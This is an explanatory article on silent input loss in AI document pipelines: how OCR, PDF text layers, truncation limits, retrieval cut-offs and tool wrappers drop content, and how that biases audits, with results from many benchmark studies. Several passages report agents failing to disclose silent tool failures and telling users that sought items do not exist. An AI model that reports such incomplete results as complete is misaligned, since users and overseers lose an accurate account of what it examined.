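# Silent input loss in AI document pipelines and the bias it puts into conclusions

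## What is silent input loss?

Silent input loss occurs when some of the source content fails to reach an AI model, without warning to the model or the user. The model's conclusion then covers less material than its reader assumes. Organisations use large language models to review contracts, inspection reports, medical files and the logs of other AI systems, but the models rarely work from the original documents. Other software first converts each file into text, often shortens it, and selects the parts to pass on.

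Much of the research on the problem concerns agents, models that work through a task by calling tools and reading the results. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) argue that whether an agent can interpret a document's formatting reliably depends more on how files are converted into text than on the model's reasoning. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about US Treasury Bulletins, a government publication full of financial tables, baseline agents working from the original PDFs failed 40–50% of the time because of parsing errors such as misread numbers, corrupted text and misaligned tables.

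### From a scanned page to a verdict

Suppose an engineer scans a 40-page paper inspection report on a pumping station and saves it as a PDF. A reviewer wants to know whether any valve failed its pressure test.

A PDF exported from a word processor normally contains a text layer, which is the set of characters stored in the file. These characters can differ from what the page shows. A plain scan contains only images of the pages, so it has no text layer.

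Extraction uses software called a parser to turn the file into text or data that a model can receive. For a scan, this takes two steps. Layout analysis locates the blocks of text on the page, and optical character recognition (OCR) reads the characters in each block. If layout analysis misses a block, OCR never runs on it. *The Character Error Vector* (Bourne, Simbeye and Nockels, 2026) treats the two steps as separate sources of error. Many newer systems combine them in a vision-language model, which generates the text directly from the page image.

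The pipeline then cuts the text into passages. A regulatory-compliance system described in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) used passages of 500 to 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It labelled each passage with details such as the exhibit and the year, and stored it with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning.

Retrieval searches this store and passes on only the best-matching passages. The first version of the compliance system combined searches by meaning and by keyword, re-ranked the results and gave the model between 15,000 and 25,000 tokens, or a few dozen passages. Retrieval is meant to leave material out, so an omission counts as loss only when the omitted passage is relevant to the question.

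Some systems skip this step and supply the whole document. *EviSearch* (2026), a system for extracting data from clinical trial publications, uses both approaches. One of its agents receives the full parsed text and an image of every page. The other starts without the document and searches the parsed text, so it cannot find values printed only inside a figure. Models accept a limited amount of input, so software may truncate a whole document, cutting it off at a fixed length.

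Finally, the model receives the question and the selected text and writes an answer, which a person or another program turns into a verdict, such as "no failed tests" or a tick in a column. Because each step uses the previous step's output, a paragraph lost during extraction is also missing from the passages, the search results and the evidence behind the verdict, unless the system separately supplies the original page.

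### Loss, alteration and addition

*ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful parser as one that preserves "all and only" the content of the source. A parser can fail this standard by losing content, changing it, or adding content that was never in the source. Even the strongest systems in the benchmark scored only about 90%. The researchers' employer sells the top-ranked parser, which is a reason to treat the ranking with caution, but the definition is useful.

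*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested OCR systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship and found all of these faults. (CER is the character error rate, the usual measure of OCR quality.) Vision-language models sometimes skipped large parts of a page, at the beginning, middle or end. They also corrected the original spelling, replaced some people's names with those of others, and added names to lists. They wrote plausible words for unreadable regions, despite an instruction to mark them as illegible. The archive is used for human rights investigations, where an added name could be as harmful as a missing one.

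Silent input loss concerns missing content, including meaning removed by an alteration that leaves every word in place. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract in which the parties had struck out "ninety (90)" days and written sixty, and had struck out a daily penalty of $5,000 and replaced it with $2,000. OCR kept all the words but dropped the strike-through lines. The model then received a clause with two deadlines and two penalties, and attributed the confusion to "drafting errors".

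Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of loss on 76 real policy documents. They asked a model to list the requirements that the author had marked in red or highlighted, and scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked requirements found with the share of listed requirements that were correct. The model scored 0.690 with a parser that preserved and labelled the formatting, 0.150 with the widely used converter Docling, and 0.075 with plain text. With Docling's output, it also wrongly listed unmarked requirements about four times as often as with the formatting-aware parser. The team built that parser themselves, but the model still scored 0.586 with another tool that keeps formatting, so most of the improvement over plain text comes from preserving the marks.

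### Silent and loud failure

A loud failure produces an error that the model or the user can read, such as a password prompt, a timeout or a message that the file is corrupt. In a silent failure, the operation appears to succeed. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which an agent then presents as "the records". In the paper's audit of scientific databases, the agent generally disclosed loud failures but often did not disclose silent ones.

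Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared explicit errors with silent ones by injecting a fault into one tool at a chosen point in multi-step tasks. When the tool returned an explicit error, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a shifted number or a list with an entry missing, they did so in 58.8%. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they caught the error. The six models tested were smaller or older than the best models of late 2026.

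Suppose page 23 of the pumping-station report is a faint carbon copy recording that valve 7 failed its pressure test. The OCR software finds no legible characters and returns an empty string. The pipeline logs no error because real documents contain blank pages, so an empty string is a valid result. The text of page 22 runs into the text of page 24. A search for failed pressure tests brings up passages about valves that passed. The model reads them and writes that the report records no failed tests and that all the valves examined met the required standard.

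That answer looks right because it is fluent and specific and follows from the text the model received. The model would have written the same answer if page 23 had been blank in the original. A reader who checks the answer against the extracted text will find that they agree, because the failed test is missing from both.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) documented the same ambiguity in commercial data services. A people-search service returned 28,417 results for the seniority level "vp" and none for "vice_president", and reported success both times. The service did not recognise the longer term, but its reply looked the same as if no such people existed. When models encountered failures of this type in full runs, they detected the failure in 12% of cases and told the user in 41% that the thing sought did not exist.

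Missing images can have a similar effect. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat and asked models whether a given medical finding was present. The three multimodal models whose answers normally depended on the X-ray answered "No" every time they gave an answer. One of them, Gemma 4, usually declined to answer when it received the cat photograph, often on the grounds that there was no chest. Another model in the study answered "Yes" to everything, with or without an X-ray. So losing the input does not lead every system to report a clean result. A model may also refuse to answer when the substitute is plainly the wrong kind of input, but a missing page in a long text is much harder to notice.

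### What a review reports

In an automated audit, a model applies a fixed question or set of criteria to many records, and software or staff combine the answers. A safety review uses the same method to look for harm or danger, such as signs of impending equipment failure in maintenance logs or forbidden actions in an AI agent's transcripts. The output is usually a rate, a list of findings or an all-clear, and input loss affects each differently.

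A rate is the share of records that have some property, such as the share of inspections that failed. If the missing records resemble the remaining ones, losing many of them makes the estimated rate less precise but does not bias it. If failed inspections are more likely to go missing than successful ones, the estimate is too low, and adding more records from the same pipeline does not correct it.

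A list of findings identifies the individual records that need attention. In 2025, for example, staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs used a model to pick out contracts for possible cancellation. Input loss makes such a list incomplete, though the remaining entries may all be correct. It can also create false entries. If a model receives the page describing a defect but not the later page recording the repair, it will report a defect that no longer exists.

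An all-clear is the most vulnerable of these outputs to lost input, because it covers everything in the collection. One lost page can make it false, even if the model read the rest accurately. But a reviewer who has found one genuine violation knows that at least one exists, whatever else is missing.

### Character and word error rates

Developers usually judge extraction quality by error rates. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025), which covers the digitisation of Italian Supreme Court judgments, gives the standard formula for the character error rate (CER):

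CER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of characters that OCR replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of characters in a correct transcript. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to words. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) explains that WER is often higher than CER because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. Both can exceed 1 when the output contains many insertions. If the page reads "hello" and the software returns "hello world", the six inserted characters (including the space) divided by the five in the correct transcript give a CER of 1.2.

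Both rates average over a whole text and count every error equally. In a report of 200,000 characters, 2,000 scattered misreadings or the loss of one 2,000-character page would each produce a CER of 1%. A reader can work around most of the misreadings, but the lost page may have contained the only failed test.

CER also counts every wrong letter equally, whatever its effect on meaning. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, compare the misreading "strategicallv", which anyone can correct, with the agency acronym AGFD misread as ACFD, which changes the organisation's name with no visible sign of error. Averages over a collection also hide failures on individual pages. In the Uruguayan study, the model with the lowest median CER, 1.72%, had a mean of 11.17%, because it transcribed most pages almost perfectly and failed badly on a few.

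Answers can be worse even when the error rate is lower. In a test on blurred images, *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) reports a character error rate (CER) of 0.42 for one OCR system and 0.46 for another, yet questions were answered correctly 42.83% of the time from the first system's output and 57.50% of the time from the second's. The paper attributes this to missing product names and numbers, which do far more damage than minor errors in peripheral text. Calculating an error rate also requires a correct transcript, which an organisation reviewing its own archive seldom has. The calculation assumes, too, that the parser has located the text properly, and Bourne and colleagues point out that CER is undefined on a badly parsed page.

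### When loss does no harm

Lost input does not always bias a result. Sun and colleagues ran ten OCR systems on difficult industrial documents and had a model answer questions from the output. On watermarked pages, the average OCR accuracy was 80.5%, and 90.2% of the answers were right. On pages that used strike-through, colour or underlining to convey meaning, OCR accuracy was slightly higher, at 82.9%, but only about 53% of the answers were right. With a perfect transcript, the same pipeline answered every question correctly in both groups. A model can often use the surrounding text to reconstruct letters blurred by a watermark, but if the OCR output omits a strike-through, the remaining words don't show which of two prices had a line through it.

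Statisticians therefore classify missing data by why it is missing, and treat the amount separately. The effect of a loss also depends on the question under review. Zhao and colleagues used a task that involved finding the requirements an author had flagged, and removed one type of formatting at a time. Removing highlighting lowered the average score by 0.302 and removing colour lowered it by 0.262, while removing bold, italics or strike-through changed it by no more than 0.003. A reviewer looking for the delivery deadline in the contract with the crossed-out terms would instead need the strike-through.

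## Where between the source and the model does content disappear?

Content can disappear at any stage of the pipeline, usually because the software is working as designed. The earliest losses come from the file format.

### The text layer

Adobe designed the PDF in the 1990s so that a document would look the same on any computer or printer. A page therefore consists of instructions for drawing shapes at given coordinates. *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)* (Allison, 2022) works through a one-page file that displays "Hello World!". To draw the H, the file selects a font and calls up character code "!", which points to the shape of an H in that font. This is enough for a viewer to display the page, but a parser also needs the character map, a separate table that matches the code to the letter H.

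If the map is missing or wrong, the page still looks perfect but the parser returns the wrong letters. Allison's example is a 2002 conference paper that is readable on screen. The extraction program pdftotext turned it into gibberish, while the OCR program Tesseract, which works from an image of the page, produced slightly noisy but usable text. A parser would not normally report an error in such a case, since it did extract characters. When a file lacks a usable font, the software substitutes one from the machine it is running on, so the extracted text can also differ between computers.

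Many files also leave out the spaces between words. The parser has to infer them from the gaps on the page, and may return "helloworld" or "H ello world".

A plain scan contains no stored text, so a parser that reads only stored text returns an empty string, as it should. Losses are harder to catch on mixed pages, which can combine stored text, images and letters drawn as lines. Only OCR can recover text from the last two. If a pipeline runs OCR only on pages without stored text, it skips a scanned table that has a typed heading above it. Some scanners run their own OCR and save the output as invisible text over the image. If an old scanner read the page poorly, the pipeline takes in its errors as the document's own text.

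### The DAISY transcription test

The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compared nine tools on one 317-page document, the final report of the public inquiry into the 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. The nine appear to include Google's Gemini model twice, with different prompts. The consortium works on accessible publishing, where a conversion error goes directly into a blind reader's copy. Its testers matched paragraphs between the outputs, compared about 70,000 words, and settled disagreements by checking the original page.

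The PDF's text layer, exported with Adobe Acrobat, was meant to serve as the correct transcript. Gemini's output differed from it in 3.34% of words, but most of the differences were faults in the text layer. A broken character map had put the capitals V, I and X into lower case about 175 times, giving "COvID-19" and "SUv". Some words had run together, as in "MassCasualtyCommission", and "hall" had lost its last letter. MuPDF, another program that reads stored text, reproduced the same faults, which confirmed that they were in the file, not in Acrobat's export.

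ABBYY FineReader 14, a classical OCR program, avoided the broken text layer by reading the page images. It also kept the report's own typing errors. Its seven mistakes all involved accented or non-English characters, such as "Resume" for "Résumé". Six disappeared when the testers added French to its language settings.

The vision models misread few letters but replaced some words with more likely ones. Marker, a conversion pipeline, changed "denturist" to "dentist" in all seven of its runs. Mistral's OCR service changed Portapique, the community where the shootings began, to "Portuguese" in all five of its runs. Equalify Reflow changed Highway 4 to Highway 2 in one of its five runs. Explicitly telling Gemini to transcribe word for word reduced its errors from four to between zero and two per run.

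PaddleOCR dropped digits, turning "11:30" into ":30" and "2020" into "0". It did this in some runs and not in others, so a check of a single run could easily have missed the loss. The consortium's results table lists the tool as OCR without a language model, but the accompanying text describes a vision-language model. The tool made both kinds of mistake, as it also changed "disserved" to "dissolved".

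After the testers set aside faults in the text layer, most tools had at most about a dozen errors in some 70,000 words, a good result for ordinary prose. But the test could not detect the worst kind of loss, a paragraph dropped entirely, because the testers compared only paragraphs they could match. They also left out tables and paragraphs under 100 characters. In the study of the Uruguayan archive, which used much poorer originals, vision-language models did skip large parts of pages.

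### Layout, images and attachments

A PDF doesn't have to store its text in reading order, so the parser sorts the fragments by their position on the page. On a two-column page, it may read straight across, joining each line on the left to the line beside it. Allison also describes footers that land in the middle of a paragraph, and table entries that are out of order or run together. Every word may survive these errors, so a word count wouldn't detect them, but the output no longer records which row each number belonged to.

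A table that continues onto a second page can lose its column headings even when the parser gets the order right. Suppose the pumping-station report lists its valve tests in a two-page table, with the headings "required pressure" and "measured pressure" only on the first page. The second page then lists valve numbers, each followed by two unlabelled figures. If the pipeline splits the text at the page break, retrieval can return that list alone, and the model cannot determine whether a valve fell short of the required pressure or exceeded it.

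Footnotes have a similar problem, because many PDFs do not record which text is a footnote. The table might mark valve 7 as "passed*", with a footnote that the valve passed only on the third attempt. If the footnote ends up in a different passage from the table, the model may receive the result without the qualification.

Charts and photographs disappear whenever a service sends the model only a document's text, and whether it does so can depend on the file type. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's API sends the model both the extracted text and an image of each page for a PDF, but only the text for a Word or PowerPoint file. OpenAI advises developers to convert Word and PowerPoint files to PDF if the charts matter.

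Where a user uploads a file can also affect whether the model receives its images. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can analyse images in a PDF attached to a conversation, but if the user saves the same PDF as a project file, the images "may not be included automatically".

Content can also disappear because a file is too long. Anthropic says its Claude models analyse both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Uploads above 1,000 pages fail with an error. If a user merges two 60-page reports into one PDF, the upload succeeds, but Claude doesn't analyse the charts from either report.

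Some content lies outside the main text. Allison lists annotations, bookmarks and alternative text (written descriptions of images) among the PDF contents that software may or may not extract. An annotation could be an engineer's margin comment that a reading is wrong. Emails and PDFs can also have files attached, and each file needs to be extracted separately. If the parser reads only the body of an email, the model may receive a complete message that mentions attached test results, but not the results themselves.

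Users can rarely notice any of this because services do not usually display the extracted text. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested seven commercial services and found that the same model can receive different versions of one PDF depending on whether the file arrives through an API, a cloud provider or a chat website. Knowing which model reviewed a document is therefore not enough to establish what text it received. A person can also deliberately make a file that shows one text to people and passes another to machines.

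### Length limits

A pipeline can truncate the same document several times, because the parser, the embedding model and the tool that reads files each have their own limit. The limits in the table come from Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search (a service that prepares documents for retrieval), Google Cloud's *Get text embeddings*, OpenAI's page on file inputs, and Anthropic's reference for Claude Code (an agent used mainly for programming).

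| Where the limit applies | Default limit | What happens to the rest | Who receives a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search: text from one file | 512,000 characters (Basic tier); 4 million (S1 tier) | It does not enter the search index | The administrator, in the indexing history |
| Gemini embeddings: one passage | 2,048 tokens | It has no effect on the embedding | The developer, through a flag in the response |
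| Responses API: one spreadsheet sheet | First 1,000 rows | The API does not parse it | The documentation mentions no notice |
| Claude Code: one reading of a text file | 25,000 tokens | The model can request it separately | The model |

The spreadsheet limit is the easiest to run into. If a sheet lists 4,000 inspections in date order, the API parses only the oldest quarter of them. It also gives the model the column headings and a summary written by another model, which may make the sample look like an overview of the whole sheet. For detailed analysis, OpenAI recommends a different tool that lets the model run calculations on the file. Row limits can also cause errors without AI, and in 2020 one removed positive Covid tests from England's daily figures.

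Google's embedding service returns an error if a request exceeds 20,000 tokens in total. But if a single passage exceeds 2,048 tokens, "any excess is silently truncated" unless the developer has turned truncation off, in which case the request fails. For Google Cloud customers, the response includes a field showing whether truncation occurred, but this helps only if their software checks it. The full passage may remain in the store, but its embedding represents only the beginning, so a search by meaning is unlikely to find anything that appears only at the end.

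A passage short enough for one embedding model may be too long for another. The regulatory-compliance system's passages would fit well within Gemini's limit, but most would exceed the 512-token limit of two open models that Google also offers.

In Azure AI Search, truncation produces a warning, "Truncated extracted text to X characters". According to Microsoft, warnings do not stop indexing, and an administrator has to open the run's history to read them, even when the run's status is "Success". The model that answers questions from the index receives only search results, not the warnings. Administrators can also set the software to allow a certain number of failed documents, so that one corrupt file does not halt a large job. Each failure is recorded as an error in the history, but the document does not appear in searches of the index.

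Even finding out the limit can be difficult. Microsoft's page on warnings gives 32,000 characters for the free tier and 64,000 for Basic, while its page on service limits gives figures eight times as high.

Other indexing software has lower limits. Elastic's search engine, which many organisations run themselves, extracts at most 100,000 characters from an attached file by default, or about 50 pages at 2,000 characters each, though a developer can remove the limit. Lawyers use Veritas' eDiscovery Platform to search large collections of email for evidence in legal disputes. Veritas' *Document indexing limitations in the eDiscovery Platform* describes a "Crawler Truncated" label that the software adds to any message whose body exceeds 512 KB. Only indexed text is searchable, so a lawyer also needs to look for messages with this label.

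Claude Code is the only product in the table that notifies the model when content is left out. When a file exceeds the token limit, the model receives the first part with a notice headed "PARTIAL view", which states how much of the file it has and how to read more. By default, reading a whole file larger than 256 KB produces an error. Claude Code's file-name search returns at most 100 files and adds a flag if more matched.

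When the product's tool for searching inside files could not process a search pattern, it used to return "No files found", even if the text was there. Anthropic has since replaced that message with an error explaining the problem. The tool still skips any file on a project's ignore list unless the model names the file directly.

Upload features often handle long documents by combining truncation with retrieval. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that the service gives the model up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly. If a single document is longer, the model receives the beginning and can reach the rest only by searching for it. If several documents together exceed the limit, the service divides half of the 110,000 tokens equally among them and the other half in proportion to what remains of each. With ten reports of 50,000 tokens each, the model would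 directly receive about 11,000 tokens of each, or 22%. The page names models that are no longer current and includes a warning that the details may change, so the exact figures may be out of date. ChatGPT now accepts documents of up to 2 million tokens. If the older limit still applied, the model would directly receive 5.5% of a document that long.

### Retrieval and the first page of results

When the model can reach text only through search, the parts it receives depend on the number and wording of its searches. In the same guide, OpenAI says that its GPT models ran one search per question and its reasoning models typically ran two or three. It recommends the feature for specific questions, such as what a company's early retirement policy is, and warns that the system can struggle to summarise very large documents or compare several of them.

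A retrieval system can leave out relevant passages because it normally returns a fixed number, or as many as fit within a token limit, regardless of how many are relevant. Suppose a station's archive holds 200 inspection reports, each in its own passage, and the system returns 30 passages. That may be enough if someone asks when the station last replaced valve 7. But if they ask how many inspections found a fault, the model can count at most 30, even if 90 did. The software reports success in both cases.

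The selection also depends on how the question is worded. A search for failed pressure tests ranks passages by how closely they resemble that phrase, so a dozen paragraphs on the procedure for failed tests may rank above the one about valve 7, which "would not hold". Extraction errors make this worse. A keyword search for "Casualty Commission" may miss "MassCasualtyCommission" in the Nova Scotia report, where extraction ran the words together.

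Databases cause a similar loss when they return results in pages or limit how many they return. Singh and colleagues audited scientific databases that agents use through ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools. A search of one of them, the molecular structure archive EMDB, returned at most 1,000 of its more than 61,000 entries, or less than 2%. In the European Union's register of clinical trials, an agent misjudged how complete its results were because they came in pages.

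Some searches returned nothing. When asked for trials with "FDAAA 801 violations", meaning breaches of a US law on reporting trial results, the agent searched ClinicalTrials.gov for the whole phrase and found none. The search term that works is "FDAAA 801". ClinicalTrials.gov also labels trials whose sponsors have published no results "No Results Posted". For such a trial, the agent's tool returned a success message and an empty list of outcomes, so the agent could not tell whether the results were unpublished or the tool had failed to fetch them.

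### Wrappers that omit fields

An agent usually queries a database through a wrapper, a small program that sends the request to the database's API and passes back the reply. First the API's developers and then the wrapper's choose which fields to include, so the agent may not receive a fact that anyone can see on the database's website. The reply is still valid under the wrapper's specification, which never included the missing field, so the wrapper can't report the loss.

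BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, gives each genome scores for completeness and contamination. The API returned these scores, but the ToolUniverse wrapper dropped them. An agent could therefore base its analysis on a contaminated genome with no sign that a contamination score existed. For ClinVar, which collects laboratories' reports on genetic variants, the wrapper omitted the field showing which reports counted towards the overall classification. From Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, the agent received values without their units.

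Singh and colleagues sorted such failures into seven locations along the path from the database to the agent's answer.

| Location | What goes wrong | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The database itself | The source lacks or blurs the information | ChIP-Atlas files a chemically modified protein under the name of the unmodified one |
| API, complete gap | The website has a function that the API lacks | KEGG's tools for mapping biological pathways |
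| API, partial gap | The API leaves out some fields or filters | AMPSphere's estimates of whether a molecule kills microbes or damages blood cells |
| Wrapper, complete gap | The API has a function that no wrapper offers | AMPSphere's totals for the whole database |
| Wrapper, partial gap | The wrapper drops fields that the API returns | BV-BRC's genome quality scores |
| Agent, usability | The agent cannot use the output | No confirmed case |
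| Agent, interpretation | The agent misreads the output | A logarithmic significance score read as a raw count |

The last example shows how large a misreading can be. The agent took a score of 500 for a count of 500. The score is −10 × log₁₀(q), where q measures how likely the finding is to be a false positive, so a score of 500 means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰.

The team used a language model to compare the documentation for each database, API and wrapper and to list suspected inconsistencies. It then wrote test queries for each suspicion and ran them through an agent several times. Two of the researchers repeated the tests by hand for 15 databases and confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. Of those failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The other 14 arose in the database itself or in the agent's interpretation, or could not be traced. Missing data or fields were the most common problem.

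Each of the 198 test cases began as a suspected fault, so the figure of 91 out of 198 (46%) measures how often the suspicions were correct, not how often such tools fail. The researchers warn that the proportions are not representative. They also say in one place that they chose the 15 databases at random, and in another that they chose them based on documented signs of failure. If the second account is right, the sample is skewed further towards faulty tools.

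The locations of the failures are more informative than their rate. Of the 91 failures, 77 arose before the agent received anything. The agent ran on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and a stronger one would probably have made fewer interpretation mistakes, but it could not have read a field that the wrapper had removed unless it had another route to the database and a reason to use it.

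## Which content goes missing most often?

Extraction errors are most common in tables, charts, very long or wide pages, difficult handwriting, historical print, less common scripts, and text whose meaning depends on its formatting. Ordinary typed prose has the fewest. This evidence comes from benchmarks that compare a system's output with a correct transcript. Most benchmark scores combine missing content with altered and added content, so a low score means that a system handled a page badly, but not necessarily that it dropped content.

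*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) began the line of research that links these errors to the answers a model gives. The study used 8,561 page images to test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions from retrieved passages. Even with the best OCR system, performance was at least 14% lower than with correct text. Later studies have examined which pages cause the shortfall.

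### Long pages, wide pages and tables

Sun and colleagues sampled 10,000 documents from 12 industries. Most had a simple structure, but 11 difficult types caused a disproportionate share of failures. They then built the InduOCRBench benchmark from 570 documents with 3,402 pages. The table shows averages across the ten OCR systems they tested, each connected to the same search-and-answer pipeline.

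| Document type | OCR accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very long pages, such as receipts and phone screenshots | 23.6% | 42.6% |
| Very wide pages, such as project timelines | 28.1% | 49.1% |
| Tables that continue onto another page | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Historical books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Very high-resolution pages | 78.8% | 85.2% |
| Text with meaningful formatting | 82.9% | 52.8% |
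| Unusual fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |

The ten systems' OCR scores average 82.9% on ordinary documents. Scores vary widely between systems, especially on historical books, where one widely used pipeline, MinerU2, scored 0.1% and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored 87.1%. No system did well on tables that continued onto another page, where the best score was 53.2%. All ten systems date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

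Table scores also fell the most when the ten systems moved from OmniDocBench, a common test of document parsing, to the harder InduOCRBench. Their average fell from 83.1% to 54.5% for tables and from 90.7% to 79.4% for text. The table score depends on both the arrangement of the cells and their contents, so a system can lose marks even when it returns every number. Arrangement errors still matter, because a reviewer of the pumping-station report would attribute a pressure reading in the wrong row to the wrong valve.

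These figures do not estimate how much of a typical archive goes missing, because Sun and colleagues deliberately included many more difficult documents than an organisation would normally hold. They also kept only the first 20 pages of longer documents, so the benchmark cannot detect losses after that point.

### Crossed-out, coloured and underlined text

Text whose formatting carries meaning is the exception in the table. Systems read it as accurately as ordinary documents, but the pipeline answered only about 53% of the questions about it correctly. In the contract with the crossed-out terms, for example, the OCR output read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", with nothing to show which deadline was in force.

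Sun and colleagues compared the output of one OCR system, PaddleOCR-VL, with correct text to find where answers went wrong. On very long and very wide pages, search retrieved about 22 percentage points less of the evidence needed, and the share of correct answers fell by 20 to 22 points, mostly because the model never received the right passage. On text with meaningful formatting, search retrieved only 11 points less of the evidence, but correct answers fell by 41 points. The model often received the right passage without the formatting needed to interpret it.

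The team wrote the questions for these documents by hand and aimed them at formatting, such as underlined text or notes in red. GPT-5 wrote the questions for the other document types, without that focus. The 53% therefore applies to questions that depend on formatting, and a reviewer asking about something else would lose less. The figure for correct text is also uncertain, because the paper's main results give 100% for every document type, while a follow-up analysis gives an average of 89.76%.

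### Charts and formatting in business documents

*ParseBench*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, scores each kind of content separately. It has 2,078 pages, mainly from insurance filings, financial reports and government documents. The team tested 14 parsing methods, including general vision-language models and commercial parsers.

| Kind of content | Best score | Median score | Lowest score |
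|---|---|---|---|
| Text, complete and in the right order | 90.0% | 86% | 66.9% |
| Tables | 90.7% | 76% | 55.1% |
| Meaningful formatting, such as strike-through and headings | 85.2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Charts | 78.1% | 21% | 0.9% |

LlamaParse, which the researchers' employer sells, leads on tables, formatting and charts. An outside system, dots.ocr 1.5, has the best text score but the lowest chart score, 0.9%. An organisation that chose a parser for its text accuracy could therefore lose nearly all the usable data in its charts.

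A parser can score near zero on charts and still return the numbers. The benchmark checks up to ten values per chart, and each must appear in a table with the right labels. Numbers returned as loose text fail the check, although a search could still find them. The text score averages many checks for missing sentences, invented sentences and wrong order, so a score of 90% does not mean that 10% of the text is missing. It also covers only fairly simple pages, because the team removed those with substantial tables or charts from this part of the test.

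Spending more on general models did not solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash gained about four points overall with more reasoning, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all more expensive models from early 2026, scored below Gemini 3 Flash on its cheapest setting.

### Handwriting

The best system on OmniDocBench, which consists mostly of printed documents, now scores 96.34%. In *WildHandBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same scoring formula to 500 difficult handwritten documents, including medical records, letters and government papers. The best of 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71.85%, while people who read each page once without help scored 77.09%.

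Handwritten tables were hardest for the models. The best model scored 60.44% on them, while people scored 74.78%. On running text, the best model made fewer errors than people did. Specialised OCR models did worse than general ones, although they often lead on printed pages. A tool's score on print is therefore a poor guide to how well it will read a handwritten logbook.

Some handwriting causes little trouble. The ten systems in InduOCRBench average 84.1% on handwritten documents, slightly better than on ordinary ones. In *METATR*, Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026) compared 16 systems on 453 images, most of them historical. Fourteen had higher character error rates on handwriting than on print, but Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 31.2% on handwriting and 53.5% on print. This may be because the printed pages included old multi-column newspapers, and text in the wrong order also raises the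 error rate.

Errors in transcribing handwriting are hard to notice because models tend to replace what they cannot read with something plausible. *WildHandBench* used a separate language model to estimate how likely each wrong reading was as text. It attributed an error to expectations about language if the wrong reading was more likely than the words on the page, or if the transcription added text that was not on the page. By this measure, expectations accounted for 63–91% of the models' errors and 49% of people's. People were more likely than models to leave a partial transcription when they could not read something.

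In *OmniHandwritingOCR*, Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) found the same behavior in a benchmark of 77,572 images, many of them from students' mathematics answers. The reference transcripts preserve the writers' mistakes, such as misspellings and miscopied numbers, but some models corrected them. In an inspection log, a miscopied number could be what the auditor is looking for. The reference transcripts also omit crossed-out text. This makes sense for schoolwork, but a crossed-out pressure reading might be evidence that someone changed a result.

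In the most extreme cases, almost all of the original text is lost. *CHURRO* (2025), a study of historical text recognition, describes an 18th-century Dutch letter that a model could not read. The model recognised the kind of document and wrote text such as "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). A pipeline that checks only for empty pages would accept this as a transcription.

### Languages and scripts

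The largest differences are between scripts, or writing systems. In *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) turned real text in 158 scripts into images and asked 14 models to transcribe them. They counted a transcription as accurate if its character error rate was at most 5%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was accurate on 95.3% of sentences in the Latin script. On nine other widely used scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Devanagari, it averaged 82.7%. On the remaining 148 it averaged 7.7%, and no other model did better. Many of those scripts are historical, but they also include Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use.

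Averaged across models and scripts, only 6.0% of outputs were empty, while 68.4% were in the wrong script and 13.1% were meaningless strings. A model shown Gujarati might write Devanagari, for example. The software reports no error, and the next step in the pipeline receives fluent text unrelated to the page, although Kargaran and colleagues say that these failures are not silent because the model produces visible text. One model, dots.ocr, returned nothing in 42.1% of cases, which a pipeline could wrongly treat as blank pages.

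Giving GPT-4.1 the language, the script and a list of the characters in the image raised its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. The images were cleaner than most scans because the researchers generated them from digital text. When they artificially aged the images, scores fell for all six models tested on the aged versions.

Stronger models also show wide gaps between languages on real pages. In *METATR*, Gemini 3 Pro had the best average rank of the 16 systems, and its character error rate was 1.1% on Czech and 67.2% on Khmer. In *CHURRO*, the similarity between Mistral OCR's output and the correct text was 58.6% for handwritten English and 2.7% for handwritten Hebrew. A company that reviews safety reports from several countries could therefore receive nearly complete text from one site and almost none from another.

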